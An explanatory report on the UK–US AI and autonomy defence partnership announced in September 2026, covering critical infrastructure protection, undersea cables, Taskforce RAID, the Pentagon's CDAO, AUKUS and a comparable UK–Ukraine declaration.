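# The UK–US defence partnership on AI and critical infrastructure, announced in September 2026

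## Background: critical infrastructure, military AI and the UK–US alliance

The UK–US "AI and Autonomy partnership" is a plan for the British and American defence ministries to work together on artificial intelligence (AI) that helps protect critical national infrastructure, meaning the power, water, communications, transport and other systems a country cannot do without. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the UK was developing the partnership, which he called an AI defence partnership. The two countries have shared intelligence, nuclear technology and military bases for decades.

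### What counts as critical national infrastructure

The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the state's adviser on physical and personnel security, gives the British government's official definition of critical infrastructure in *Contact Us* (2025). The definition covers assets, facilities, systems, networks and processes, along with the workers who run them. An element qualifies if its loss or compromise could have a "major detrimental impact" on essential services, taking into account deaths and economic and social effects, or a "significant impact" on national security, national defence or the functioning of the state. The label therefore applies to particular elements within a sector, so a large substation might qualify where a village transformer would not. A lead government department classifies the elements in each sector. Some chemical and civil nuclear sites are included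 simply because an accident or attack there could endanger the public.

The UK has thirteen critical infrastructure sectors: chemicals, civil nuclear, communications, defence, emergency services, energy, finance, food, government, health, space, transport and water. NPSA's list has fourteen entries, although its heading gives the total as thirteen, because it lists data centres separately. Margaret Read, an official in the Treasury's infrastructure unit, put data centres under communications when she gave evidence to a House of Lords committee in June 2026. Neither members nor witnesses had yet had the chance to correct the transcript, National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026). The government argued that critical status for data centres would deter cyber criminals, but did not answer when The Record, a cyber-security news site, asked how.

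Private companies own much of the UK's critical infrastructure. The government's *Public Summary of Sector Security and Resilience Plans* (2017) described a "significant proportion" of it as privately owned. Britain sold its telephone, gas, water and electricity companies and many of its ports in the 1980s and 1990s, and commercial groups have laid most of the modern data cables. Foreign consortia often own the infrastructure at sea, and Capacity, a telecoms trade publication, reports that some include investors from countries that are not allies.

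Undersea infrastructure best shows why critical infrastructure is hard to protect. The UK's network includes about 64 telecommunications cables, ten electricity interconnectors (power cables joining the grids of two countries) and three gas interconnectors, according to *The United Kingdom’s Subsea Infrastructure* (Malcolm and Chapsos, 2026). The telecommunications cables carry roughly 99% of the UK's international data traffic, according to the government white paper *Critical Undersea Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (DCMS, 2026). Pipelines supply 74% of the country's gas (Martin, 2026, *UK proposes 14-year prison terms for undersea cable sabotage*). Much of this infrastructure lies unprotected on or just under the seabed and comes ashore at a small number of places. Two cables at Bude in Cornwall carry about 75% of British transatlantic capacity, according to *Why Subsea Cable Risks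 Threaten UK Critical Sectors* (Telco Magazine).

However, the cable network has plenty of spare capacity. When one cable fails, traffic usually takes another route and the public notices nothing. Nobody seems to have worked out how many cables could fail before rerouting stopped working, and a parliamentary committee found "limited understanding" of this.

Private ownership makes undersea cables harder to protect. A company has reason to protect a cable up to the value of its own business, while the country bears the rest of the loss. Malcolm and Chapsos found that government and industry see the threat differently, and some of their interviewees worried about treating an ordinary commercial risk as a security matter. In Parallel Parliament's *Subsea Telecommunications Cables* (2026), the chair of the committee that examined the cables complained that responsibility within the state is spread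 across at least eight departments and seven agencies. Polly Copeman, who works for a private threat-intelligence company, told the Lords committee that the Royal Navy now has a wider remit to protect undersea infrastructure, but still has to agree with private owners how often to patrol a cable and what to do if it finds something.

Infrastructure on land is hard to protect mostly because it is open. Power lines cross hundreds of miles of countryside, and ports have to let in outside ships and lorries. Failures can also spread from one system to another. Martin Frobisher of Network Rail, which runs the railway tracks, told the same committee that if the whole grid went down suddenly, electric trains would stop where they were, many of them outside stations. The grid operator must be able to restore 60% of regional demand within 24 hours and all of it within five days.

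### Physical attack, cyber attack and sabotage short of war

A physical attack breaks or blocks something by force. In September 2026, for example, the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen, were attacking energy infrastructure in Saudi Arabia (ABC News, *Andy Burnham seeks common ground with Trump at the UN*, 2026). It was clear who was responsible, and Burnham authorised a Royal Air Force plane to refuel the Saudi jets that were shooting down Houthi missiles.

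Cyber attackers use computers and networks to steal data, lock files for ransom or interfere with machinery that software controls. AI tools have recently made such attacks quicker and cheaper. Food supply is among the sectors that the UK classes as critical. In October 2026 Ahold Delhaize, which owns grocery chains, confirmed that "malicious actions" were behind cyber outages affecting its brands, The Record reported.

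Sabotage below the threshold of war is damage that a state arranges in a way it can deny and keeps too limited to provoke an armed reply. Officials call this "hybrid" or "grey zone" activity. On the evening of 4 August 2026, a drone loaded with explosives turned up near a Ukrainian plane at Leipzig/Halle Airport, a freight hub that handles supplies for Ukraine. Four weeks later, the German government blamed Russia, citing intelligence about the people involved, as well as components, explosives and a detonator that investigators recognised from earlier Russian operations (ABC News, *Germany blames Russia for last month's attempted drone attack at Leipzig airport*, 2026). "Low-level" agents seem to have carried out the plan. The interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, told reporters, "We are not at war, but we are a daily target of hybrid attacks" (Kottasová and Shukla, *Germany blames Russia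 for drone attack on Leipzig airport*, 2026).

Sabotage like the Leipzig bomb differs from a Houthi missile strike in the time and doubt that come between the act and any response. Both are physical attacks, and a cyber attack can also be deniable.

The cause of damage to infrastructure is hardest to establish under the sea. According to Malcolm and Chapsos, natural hazards, fishing gear and anchors cause most of the damage to British undersea infrastructure. At least eleven cables were damaged or cut in the Baltic between October 2023 and the end of 2025, and many people suspected Russia. Martin notes that officials from several North Sea and Baltic countries have since told The Record they increasingly believe the breaks were accidents. German prosecutors have indicted a Ukrainian former special forces officer over the destruction of the Nord Stream gas pipelines in 2022, but Ukraine denies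 any role.

Still, Russia does appear to practise cutting cables. In spring 2026, British, Norwegian and American forces tracked and confronted Russian vessels that were rehearsing the use of a new cable-disabling device near the Arctic archipelago of Svalbard. The account comes from two anonymous Western officials cited in MarineLink's *NATO Allies Disrupt Russian Subsea Cable Sabotage Exercise* (2026), a Reuters report. The vessels left without finishing the exercise and damaged nothing. The Kremlin consistently denies carrying out sabotage in NATO countries. The public evidence that Russia is preparing to cut cables is much stronger than the evidence that it has been cutting them.

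### What military AI does

Surveying a cable in international waters is legal, and ships slow down for many ordinary reasons. In 2025 the analytics firm Windward counted 13,079 vessels "drifting" in the North Sea, meaning that they moved slowly over or near pipelines and cables. That was 52% more than in 2024, and too many for any navy to check each one in person.

Sorting through that much data is one of the main uses of military AI. Engineers train a program on past sonar, radar or ship-tracking records until it can score new ones by how closely they resemble those of a threat, such as a submarine or a ship loitering over a pipeline. Analysts then focus on the records with high scores. But if nearly all of those 13,079 ships were innocent and the program wrongly flagged one in a hundred, staff would have to investigate about 130 false alarms from one sea in one year. Raising the score needed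 to trigger an alert would reduce the false alarms, but staff would miss more of the real threats.

Other software helps with planning. Staff enter their ships' positions, fuel levels, the weather and the latest reports, and the software ranks options for which vessel to send where. An officer can accept or reject the suggestion. The software can also summarise a day's message traffic in a page.

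AI also steers uncrewed vehicles, and there is little alternative under water. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so an operator cannot steer a deeply submerged drone by radio the way a pilot on the ground flies an aerial one. Unless the drone trails a cable, onboard software has to hold its depth, estimate its position and steer it around obstacles.

That ability to carry out a task without a person directing each step is called autonomy. It comes in degrees and is best judged task by task, since a vehicle may navigate by itself but still need a human order to fire. An uncrewed vehicle has very little autonomy if someone steers it remotely throughout. Autonomy also does not require anything now called AI. Homing torpedoes steered themselves towards the noise of ships in the 1940s.

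Interoperability means that two countries' forces and systems can work together, for example by sharing data. If an American aircraft detects a submarine and a British frigate receives the report in a form its crew can use, the aircraft and the frigate are interoperable, even if no part of one fits the other. Interchangeability means that one country's weapon or part works on the other's platform (the ship, vehicle or aircraft that carries it), as when a British undersea drone fired an American torpedo in September 2026. Interchangeability is harder to achieve than interoperability because the connectors, launching gear, software and safety rules all have to match.

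### How closely the two countries already work together

Intelligence is the oldest part of the peacetime relationship. In 1946 the two governments agreed to collect and share signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic emissions). That deal grew into the Five Eyes arrangement with Canada, Australia and New Zealand. According to the Institute for Government's *The US-UK special relationship*, much of the sharing is now automatic and does not normally depend on whether the president and prime minister get on.

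Congress cut Britain off from American nuclear technology in 1946, and the Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958 restored access. Britain builds its own submarines and warheads but has bought the missiles that carry the warheads from the United States since 1962, and now uses Trident. CSIS, a Washington think tank, notes in *Making the U.S.-UK Special Relationship Fit for Purpose* that the two governments extended the 1958 agreement indefinitely in 2024. Defense One (2026) argues that American forces have also made technical and operational gains from the arrangement for more than 65 years.

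The everyday ties are less well known but probably matter more to a software project. About 10,000 American military personnel serve in Britain, and British firms make roughly 15% of each F-35 fighter by value. According to a witness before a UK parliamentary committee, each country places exchange officers in the other's defence department, so officials who need to solve a problem together often already know each other.

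None of this obliges either country to follow the other into a war. Britain stayed out of Vietnam, and the United States forced Britain and France to halt their operation at Suez in 1956. In late February 2026 the British government declined to join American and Israeli strikes on Iran, offering only "defensive" help once the conflict had begun, and President Donald Trump said that then prime minister Keir Starmer was "no Winston Churchill". The joint operation against the Russian vessels near Svalbard took place that spring, which suggests that working-level cooperation can survive at least a short dispute between leaders.

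### AUKUS

The nearest precedent for the partnership is AUKUS, the security pact that Australia, the UK and the United States announced in September 2021. The pact has two parts, called pillars. Pillar 1 is meant to help Australia acquire nuclear-powered, conventionally armed submarines, as the House of Lords Library explains. Pillar 2 covers eight areas of advanced military technology, including AI and undersea systems.

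Pillar 2 of AUKUS has been slow. In April 2026 the House of Commons Defence Committee found that it would be hard to restore its credibility after a disappointing start. The following month the three defence ministers announced its first "signature project", to develop payloads, meaning the sensors and weapons that an uncrewed underwater vehicle carries. Any of the three navies should be able to fit them to its own vehicles, according to the UK government's *Cutting-edge underwater tech for AUKUS forces to be developed through landmark partnership*. The Australian Naval Institute's *Joint Statement, AUKUS Defence Ministers’ Meeting* includes protecting seabed infrastructure among the project's purposes. Deliveries should begin in 2027. The project was announced nearly five years after the pact, so a new announcement in the same field may also be slow to produce equipment.

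### Who governed in September 2026

Starmer's government negotiated the AUKUS project, but Andy Burnham was the prime minister who announced the AI partnership. Burnham, until recently a mayor in Manchester, took office on 20 July 2026 as the seventh prime minister since 2016. In *Andy Burnham's first speech as Prime Minister* (Burnham, 2026), he promised to honour Britain's defence commitments to its international partners. Trump was still the American president. ABC News reported that he and Burnham had spoken twice by telephone. Their first meeting was due on 22 September, the day of the speech to the General Assembly.

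## What was announced and what each country has committed to

Downing Street published a press release that included the partnership, *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), at 8.38 a.m. British time on 22 September 2026, more than twelve hours before Burnham spoke at the United Nations. Most of the release was about other topics, and its headline was about global work on AI and the firing of a torpedo from an undersea drone. The partnership appears in part of a bullet point, four sentences of the main text and a line in a quotation from Burnham.

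Those few lines describe the partnership as being at three different stages. In the bullet point, the two countries "prepare to go further" with it. In the main text, the prime minister "will announce the launch of work" on it. In the quotation, Burnham talks about "our new defence partnership with the United States", as if it already existed. The main text is the best guide because the start of work on a partnership is the one thing that was supposed to happen that day.

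### The speech and what followed

Burnham mentioned the partnership in one sentence of his speech to the General Assembly that evening. He said "we are developing" it with Washington to protect "our critical national infrastructure", and gave no further detail (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*).

Burnham's sentence is close to the release, but it omits the two military offices that will do the work and the word "autonomy". Someone who heard only the speech might picture software that protects power stations. Downing Street's release also covers autonomous machines and announces the launch of a heavyweight torpedo.

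Burnham (2026) was more definite about another announcement in the same speech, *PM speech at UNGA*. He said he was "tasking our security chiefs to begin work" on a National Centre for Information Defence, which would detect, attribute and disrupt disinformation campaigns by hostile states. He can instruct his security chiefs but not the US Department of War, so some of the vagueness about the partnership comes from needing another government's consent.

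Some press coverage made the plan sound firmer than it was. *British PM Burnham touts AI alliance with US* (Carter, 2026) called it an alliance in its headline, a word that normally implies a promise to help each other in a crisis, which Burnham had not made. *UK PM Andy Burnham Tells UN* (Newsroom America, 2026) kept to the official wording, that the UK "is developing" a partnership.

In *PM statement to the House of Commons*, Burnham (2026) reported back to MPs three weeks later, on 12 October. His account of his talks with Trump covered the Middle East, the Falkland Islands and a proposed ceasefire on energy targets in Russia's war with Ukraine, but not AI. He highlighted the information defence centre from his UN speech and told MPs about a new partnership with Germany against hybrid threats.

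The same statement gave an example of the two countries protecting sites together. Burnham said Britain had been in close contact with the United States about security at their shared bases after incidents at RAF Fairford and RAF Molesworth. The British government thought it "highly likely" that the Fairford incident had been coordinated in Iran. Burnham did not connect these events to the AI partnership, but I would not read much into that, since he had two wars to report on and the partnership was at an early stage.

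A week later the Foreign Office answered a question from Stuart Anderson, a Conservative MP, about how the UK was working with other countries to regulate military AI. The reply from the minister, Uma Kumaran, in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), covered a UN resolution that Britain had co-sponsored, an international process on responsible military AI known as REAIM, and work with NATO allies. It did not mention the American partnership. This is not surprising, since Anderson had asked about regulation and the partnership is a plan to build and field technology, but it suggests that the Foreign Office does not see the partnership as a way of setting rules.

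### What the wording binds anyone to

The phrases "the launch of work" and "we are developing" do not create legal obligations. A treaty binds states because they agree to specific duties and intend them to be binding. In Britain, the government normally has to lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. Ministers do not have to do this for a memorandum of understanding, which records intentions but has no legal force.

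A leader's public statement can occasionally bind a state without a treaty. In 1974 the International Court of Justice ruled that France had bound itself by publicly promising to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because the court found that French leaders meant to be held to that promise. Burnham, however, described an activity in the present tense, and his statement would still have been true when he made it even if the two governments had abandoned the project a month later.

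The political effect is larger, though still modest. Burnham named a partner, a purpose and a field of technology in front of the General Assembly, so MPs and journalists can ask what came of it. British officials can also cite the prime minister's words when they ask for staff or money. But he gave no measure of success, so almost any joint activity between the two offices, even a quarterly video call, would count as keeping his word.

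### What the partnership is supposed to do

The stated purpose is to "help the UK protect critical national infrastructure". That sentence refers only to British infrastructure, and Burnham's "our" in the speech is consistent with this. The Prime Minister's Office listed stronger deterrence and a technological edge as benefits for both countries. Britain does not offer in these texts to help guard American ports or power grids, though this may only be because British officials were writing for British readers.

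The scope runs "from sea lanes to air space". This is an odd way to describe infrastructure, because the official British definition covers particular sites and systems rather than areas that ships and aircraft pass through. The phrase is more natural for armed forces, which divide their work by area and watch for threats approaching through each one. Of the thirteen official sectors, transport is the closest match to sea lanes and airspace.

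Downing Street described the partnership's scope as running "from" one thing "to" another, which implies that it also covers things in between. These could include undersea cables, pipelines and power lines, but the description did not name them, nor did it mention cyber attacks. The release also does not make clear whether the partnership affects water companies.

The partnership is meant to let Britain "detect threats and deter our adversaries" with AI developed in both countries. Detection can help deter deniable sabotage because a state that expects to be identified has less reason to send a ship to drag its anchor over a cable. However, this works only if the victim is willing to name the culprit and respond, which AI does not determine.

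The Ministry of Defence's Taskforce RAID will work with the Department of War's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the American department's central AI office. The UK Government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* explains that Taskforce RAID is a new unit for getting AI tools to British forces quickly. The names of the two bodies are the most specific detail Downing Street gave. They let MPs know which unit to ask about, and the choice of Taskforce RAID suggests that the aim is to put tools into use.

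Together the offices are meant to speed up "the delivery of trusted, interoperable capabilities". In defence, a capability is the equipment, people and training that allow a force to do something, so a detection program doesn't count as one until people have learned to use it. "Trusted" is less clear than "interoperable". It could mean that engineers have tested a system thoroughly, that security staff have vetted its supplier, or that operators are willing to rely on it. Downing Street gave no baseline for measuring the promised acceleration, so it will be hard to show whether the partnership sped up delivery.

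### How much of this was already in AUKUS

Much of the announcement's language was familiar from AUKUS Pillar 2. In a written answer on 2 June, the Ministry of Defence said the pillar's AI stream aimed to accelerate the development of AI and autonomous capabilities and to ensure interoperability (UK Parliament, 2026).

The three AUKUS countries also have a formal agreement to develop AI and autonomous systems jointly, the Resilient Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence Technologies Project Agreement. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, said on 10 June, in reply to a question about its scope, that the agreement aimed to help the partners use these systems to carry out complex operations "with greater trust, operational effectiveness, and resilience" (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AUKUS*, 2026).

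Speed, trust, autonomy and interoperability were all aims of AUKUS before Burnham took office. The new elements are the focus on infrastructure, the pairing of these two offices, and the absence of Australia. Downing Street acknowledged the overlap, saying the partnership would "build on" technology already being developed through AUKUS.

Two countries can usually agree on a project faster than three, and AUKUS Pillar 2 has been slow, so direct contact between two delivery offices might produce useful tools sooner. But the governments may also have relabelled work they would have done anyway. The test will be whether Taskforce RAID and the CDAO produce something for infrastructure protection that was not already an AUKUS project. The torpedo firing does not count, because Downing Street described it as part of the AUKUS programme.

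### What the texts leave out

Downing Street did not mention a signed document when it described the partnership, and its phrase "the launch of work" suggests that the two governments had not yet signed one. A written arrangement between defence ministries would normally set out how they divide the tasks and costs, who owns the results, and how to handle secret information. Until the governments settle those points, engineers in the two offices can exchange ideas but will find it hard to build something together.

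The announcement names no sum of money either. Before the partnership was announced, a minister told MPs in a published parliamentary answer that the government would invest over £5 billion in autonomous systems over four years. The defence plan that includes this investment also has £1.8 billion for a "Digital Targeting Web" and some funding for Taskforce RAID. The taskforce could use its funding for joint work with the Americans, but that work would compete with its other work for money. The government has not said how much of the money, if any, it will set aside for protecting infrastructure.

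The description includes no timetable and no date for a first meeting or trial. It also does not identify any system that the two offices will develop, buy or test. The only machine mentioned in the release is Excalibur, the undersea drone that fired the torpedo.

Downing Street also did not promise any reports to Parliament or Congress. If the partnership rests on an informal understanding, MPs will not automatically get a text to examine, as they would with a treaty. They can still put written questions to the Ministry of Defence and call ministers before a committee, which is how the scope of the AUKUS agreement became public.

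The announcement also leaves out the companies that own much of the infrastructure, which may matter more in practice than the lack of a treaty. A defence ministry can watch the sea and the sky on its own, but it needs the owner's cooperation to put sensors inside a port or use the data from a cable. Downing Street named two military offices and did not say how they would work with owners, regulators or the civilian departments responsible for each sector.

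Secrecy explains some of these gaps. No government would publish a list of its least protected cables or say exactly which ship movements set off an alarm. Secrecy is a less convincing explanation for the rest. Ministers have told Parliament the name and general aims of the AUKUS agreement on AI, and have published the overall budget for autonomous systems. They could also say whether a document exists and when they expect the first trial without helping an enemy. The simplest explanation is that the two governments had not yet decided most of these things on 22 September.

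### The American commitment

According to Downing Street, the United States has committed one office, the CDAO, to working with a British unit on AI and autonomy. Downing Street's account does not specify how many people the CDAO will assign, what data or software it will share, or whether it will prioritise British infrastructure over any of its other work.

A British press release cannot commit the Department of War to anything. It is good evidence that the two sides had talked, because Downing Street is unlikely to have named an American office on the morning of Burnham's first meeting with Trump without checking first, but much weaker evidence of what the Americans think they agreed to. The accompanying quotation is from Burnham, not an American official. Firmer evidence would be a department order assigning staff to the project, a line in the department's budget, or a document signed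 by an American official.

Stan reported that Trump, speaking to the General Assembly a few hours before Burnham, rejected any global scheme to control AI. This does not settle the matter, because a president can oppose worldwide rules and still be willing to develop military AI with an ally.

### The agreement with Ukraine

Four weeks earlier, on 24 August 2026, Burnham and the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, signed another military AI deal in Kyiv, and the text of that one has been published. It is a useful comparison because it involved the same prime minister and technology.

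The UK Government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* is about a page long and has five parts. The first is a general statement that the two countries will be close partners in developing AI-enabled armed forces. It also gives the partnership a direct military purpose, which is to strengthen Ukraine's battlefield advantage.

The declaration divides the work between governments, industry and universities. The governments will develop AI models together, set up secure ways to share data and computing power, and cooperate on assurance, which means checking that a system is safe and reliable enough to use. Companies will develop and test tools for agreed military problems. Researchers will work on autonomy, assurance, cyber security and synthetic data, which is artificial data for training AI when real examples are scarce or too sensitive to share.

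Under the partnership's principles, each country keeps sovereignty over its own assets and data. Cooperation must include safeguards for data and intellectual property and follow national export laws. The results should work with NATO systems, and the two countries can extend them to trusted allies if both agree. Joint defence projects often stall over these points, so having them in writing helps, even in general terms.

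The leaders promise to steer the partnership at the highest political level and to give senior defence officials the power to drive it. They will start with pilot projects and bring forward further arrangements "within the next few months". The declaration "does not create legally binding obligations".

The agreement with Ukraine is no more enforceable than the one with the United States. It also specifies no sum of money, names no official or office, and does not require reports to either parliament. It does add a text that both leaders signed, which either side can quote if the other fails to meet its commitments.

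The deal with Ukraine also includes specific projects, which the UK government listed in a press release from the same day, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*. Britain will become the first foreign partner to get access to Avengers AI Labs, a Ukrainian platform that collects images from thousands of ordinary and infrared cameras across the battlefield. The images show millions of objects, including tanks, artillery and Shahed attack drones, and developers can use them to train AI models to recognise such objects. In return, Ukraine can draw on British universities, researchers and technology companies.

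Three British start-ups, Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral, are involved in the pilot projects. One project uses Ukrainian data and British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into a large sensor, with AI interpreting the signals. The government said it was about to install the system at a British defence site, to protect bases from protesters and people trying to gather intelligence. The system could later protect airports, prisons, railways and energy plants. In another project, the two countries will explore low-power AI chips for drones and robots.

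The fibre-optic project is closer to infrastructure protection than anything Downing Street named in connection with the American partnership, whose infrastructure work is unspecified. The project has a technology, a first type of site and a list of possible later sites. However, it is still a small trial, and the press release gives no results.

| | UK–US partnership | UK–Ukraine partnership |
|---|---|---|
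| Public basis | British press release and one sentence in a speech | Declaration signed by both leaders |
| Legal force | None | None, as the text states |
| Main purpose | Protecting British infrastructure, deterrence | Developing AI-enabled armed forces |
| Who does the work | Taskforce RAID and the CDAO | Governments, companies and universities; no office named |
| Money | No sum given | No sum given |
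| Timetable | None given | Pilots first, further arrangements within months |
| Projects | None named | Fibre-optic sensing, low-power AI chips |
| Data and intellectual property | Not mentioned | General principles agreed |
| Reports to legislatures | None promised | None promised |

The American partnership is ahead of the Ukrainian deal in one respect, since Downing Street named the two offices responsible. Comparing them is also a little unfair because Burnham announced the Ukrainian deal once there was something to sign, and the American one when work was starting. A similar declaration with Washington could still follow.

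The two partnerships may also overlap in practice. If British developers train a detection model on Ukrainian battlefield images, Taskforce RAID might want to share it with the CDAO. Under the declaration, Ukraine would have to agree first.

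## The two military AI offices that will do the work

Taskforce RAID, the British unit, was about three months old when Downing Street named the two offices in September 2026. It has £100 million and a short list of problems to solve. The CDAO, the American office, was nearly five years old at the time, and it runs software that more than half of the Department of War's three million personnel have used. The department renamed it the Super Intelligence Office in November.

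### Taskforce RAID

Keir Starmer, then prime minister, and John Healey, then defence secretary, launched the taskforce at London Tech Week on 10 June 2026. It reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff, the professional head of the British armed forces, who at the launch was Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton. Healey had become chancellor by the time the Cabinet Office published *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026), and Wes Streeting is now defence secretary.

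At the launch, the UK Government said the taskforce had "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls". Knighton (2026) explained in *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week* that these let the taskforce hire people outside the usual recruitment process, sign contracts and spend money without several layers of approval, and take problems straight to senior decision-makers. Having fewer approvals also reduces the chances for somebody to catch a bad purchase. Neither the launch announcement nor the speech gave a spending limit.

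The exemptions respond to an old complaint. A UK parliamentary committee report had urged the ministry to become more comfortable with risk-taking, rapid development and unfamiliar suppliers. Knighton recalled a delegate at a defence conference in April who said he had heard speakers there call for quick action four years in a row. A week after the launch, Coulter reported in the start-up news site Sifted that some founders and investors still expected slow procurement to undermine the taskforce.

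The ministry's page on the unit, *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)*, lists an allocation of £100 million from the Defence Investment Plan but no time period. That is about one pound in every 3,000 of the £298 billion the government plans to spend on the armed forces over the next four years. The page does not name a head or give a staff number. It lists bodies that the taskforce works with, including the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the AI Security Institute, the government's model-testing body, so the people working on its projects may well outnumber its own staff.

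The taskforce will first work on how to process intelligence data quickly. Analysts might have a satellite photograph of a port, a radio intercept and a sonar recording that all concern the same ship but are stored in three unconnected systems. Software can match the records by time, place and the ship's characteristics, then show the analyst a single track with the evidence attached. Knighton admitted that the forces should already be doing this, but said that older computer systems make it hard.

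Planning is another early target. Knighton said that military headquarters had ballooned over the past 20 to 30 years and that their planning was still slow. The taskforce will start at the Permanent Joint Headquarters, which commands British operations overseas, using several AI agents together. These are programs that can carry out tasks of many steps by themselves. One agent might draft a timetable for moving ships, another could check it against fuel and port capacity, and a third could look for assumptions that an enemy might upset. Officers would then decide what to do.

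The taskforce has two other projects. One will map radio, radar and jamming signals around a force in real time. The other will develop swarms of uncrewed vehicles. Knighton thought this was perhaps the only one of the four projects that would sound difficult to his audience of engineers and investors.

### Keeping pace with new models

Knighton's main argument in June was that the armed forces have to keep up with AI models as companies release them. His example was Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions. Models scored about 9% when the test came out in January 2025, and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released the day before the speech, scored almost 60%. Knighton wanted defence to revise its assumptions about AI every six months. He said the forces would have a clear advantage if they could exploit new models at that pace, and City AM's *UK defence chief* quoted him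 as saying "we'll lose" if they don't.

A six-month cycle seems too slow by Knighton's own figures. He cited a trend in which the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete doubles every four or five months. At that rate, models at the end of a six-month cycle would handle tasks 2.3 to 2.8 times as long as models at the start. A headquarters that reviewed its assumptions twice a year would spend much of its time planning around tools well behind the best ones.

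British forces also need permission to use the models. Most of the leading ones come from American companies, and secret military networks need special versions. In a letter to staff on the day of the launch, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*, the ministry's leaders promised to work with the US government to help Britain get access to the most capable American models, and to make such models available at every level of secrecy as soon as possible (Healey, Knighton and colleagues, 2026). The CDAO is an obvious partner because it already puts commercial models on American military networks. Downing Street did not mention model access when it announced the partnership, so the link between the two is an inference.

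### Partners, advisers and results

The first wave of partners includes Rowden, a British engineering company that had recently received £25 million from the National Wealth Fund, a state investment body, to create 500 jobs. The money was an investment in the company, not payment for taskforce work, and the launch announcement did not describe what Rowden would build. Other companies can submit ideas through an online "Industry Front Door". A submission does not lead directly to a contract, and the ministry warns that it may not reply to every one.

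The government also planned an AI Expert Advisory Group of specialists in technology, frontier AI, ethics and military delivery. It would build on the ministry's Ethics Advisory Panel. Knighton said the group had the support of Jade Leung, the prime minister's AI adviser. The taskforce's page does not mention the group, so the ministry may not have set it up yet.

Knighton reported one early result at the launch. He said the taskforce had made the delivery of new AI models that "sense and detect differently" under water much faster than expected. He gave no accuracy figure, product name or description of where the navy uses them. Of the taskforce's known work, this is the most relevant to undersea cables.

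The clearest public sign of activity since then is a £3.1 million contract for Arondite, a British defence software company with 80 staff, which the Cabinet Office announced on 2 December 2026. The contract is part of efforts "being spearheaded by Taskforce RAID". Arondite will extend Cobalt, a mission-coordination platform that the Royal Navy, 16 Air Assault Brigade and the UK Commando Force already use. The new version should let the forces replace one supplier's AI model with another's without rebuilding the rest of the system.

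That would help with Knighton's problem of keeping pace, because the military could adopt a better model without buying everything around it again. But Arondite has yet to finish the work, and the money comes from a separate £180 million scheme for British AI companies, so the contract is weak evidence that the taskforce's own budget and exemptions are producing results. In June Knighton spoke of delivering all four projects "in the next few months", but admitted this would be difficult. Nearly six months later, little information is public. Some of the work is probably secret, particularly the intelligence project, and a new unit would normally spend part of its first six months hiring.

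### The CDAO and its powers

The Pentagon created the post of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) in a December 2021 memo, cited by the Congressional Research Service (2025). CDAO's *Organization* lists the four bodies merged into the new office: the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Defense Digital Service, the office of the Chief Data Officer, and Advana, an analytics programme developed under the department's finance chief. The merged office became one of the department's senior staff offices, reporting directly to the top leadership.

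It lost that position in August 2025, when the department moved it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The CDAO's own history describes the move as a way to speed up AI adoption, while a press report at the time described fears that the Pentagon was demoting AI. The Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW’s Innovation Ecosystem* later grouped the CDAO with the research agency DARPA, the Defense Innovation Unit and other technology bodies. The under secretary, Emil Michael, leads the group as the department's chief technology officer.

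Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the CDAO new powers on 9 January 2026 in the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026). The six-page memo orders the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The CDAO can direct any part of the department to release data to people with the right clearance and a valid reason. An office that refuses a CDAO data request has seven days to justify the refusal to Michael, who can take the matter to the deputy secretary. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive rules not set by legislation.

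The memo also requires the CDAO to get the latest commercial models to military users within 30 days of their public release. This is six times as fast as the cycle Knighton proposed, although his was a target for changing plans as well as software. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely an AI system does what people intend. Knighton similarly said that greater opportunities justify greater risks, but added that Britain would not compromise on responsible use.

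Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services within 180 days, a condition central to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. If the two offices want to share a commercial model, the supplier's terms would have to meet this condition for American use and whatever Britain requires for British use.

The memo has one sentence about allies, which says the department will "leverage the access, capabilities, investments, and insights" of allies and partners to support shared objectives. That gives the department plenty of room to work with Taskforce RAID, but the sentence describes what America hopes to gain from its allies and doesn't instruct the department to give them anything.

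### What the CDAO runs

The memo assigns the CDAO seven "Pace-Setting Projects". Each has one accountable leader and reports monthly to the deputy secretary. The Department of War's *Release of the War Department’s AI Acceleration Strategy* groups the projects under fighting, intelligence and administration.

Swarm Forge looks for new ways to fight with drones and other AI systems. Agent Network develops AI agents for planning campaigns and managing battles, including selecting targets. Ender's Foundry builds simulations. In intelligence, Open Arsenal aims to turn technical information about an enemy's equipment into weapons "in hours not years", while Project Grant is supposed to make deterrence more responsive and its results easier to interpret. For the whole workforce, GenAI.mil provides access to commercial models such as Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and Enterprise Agents is meant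 to automate office work.

The CDAO says two larger programmes support these projects. The War Data Platform gives software developers standard ways to reach data across the department. Maven Smart System, which Palantir built, combines sensor data and picks out objects in it. Commanders also use it to follow and direct operations. In March 2026 the department's leadership ordered officials to make Maven a permanent programme with its own budget line.

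None of these is mainly a programme for sharing data with allies. In 2020 the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center started the AI Partnership for Defense, a forum for allies to discuss policy and good practice, with 13 founding countries including Britain. NATO may provide a more useful link. It bought its own version of Maven in 2025, so British officers who serve in NATO headquarters may know a system closely related to the CDAO's main product.

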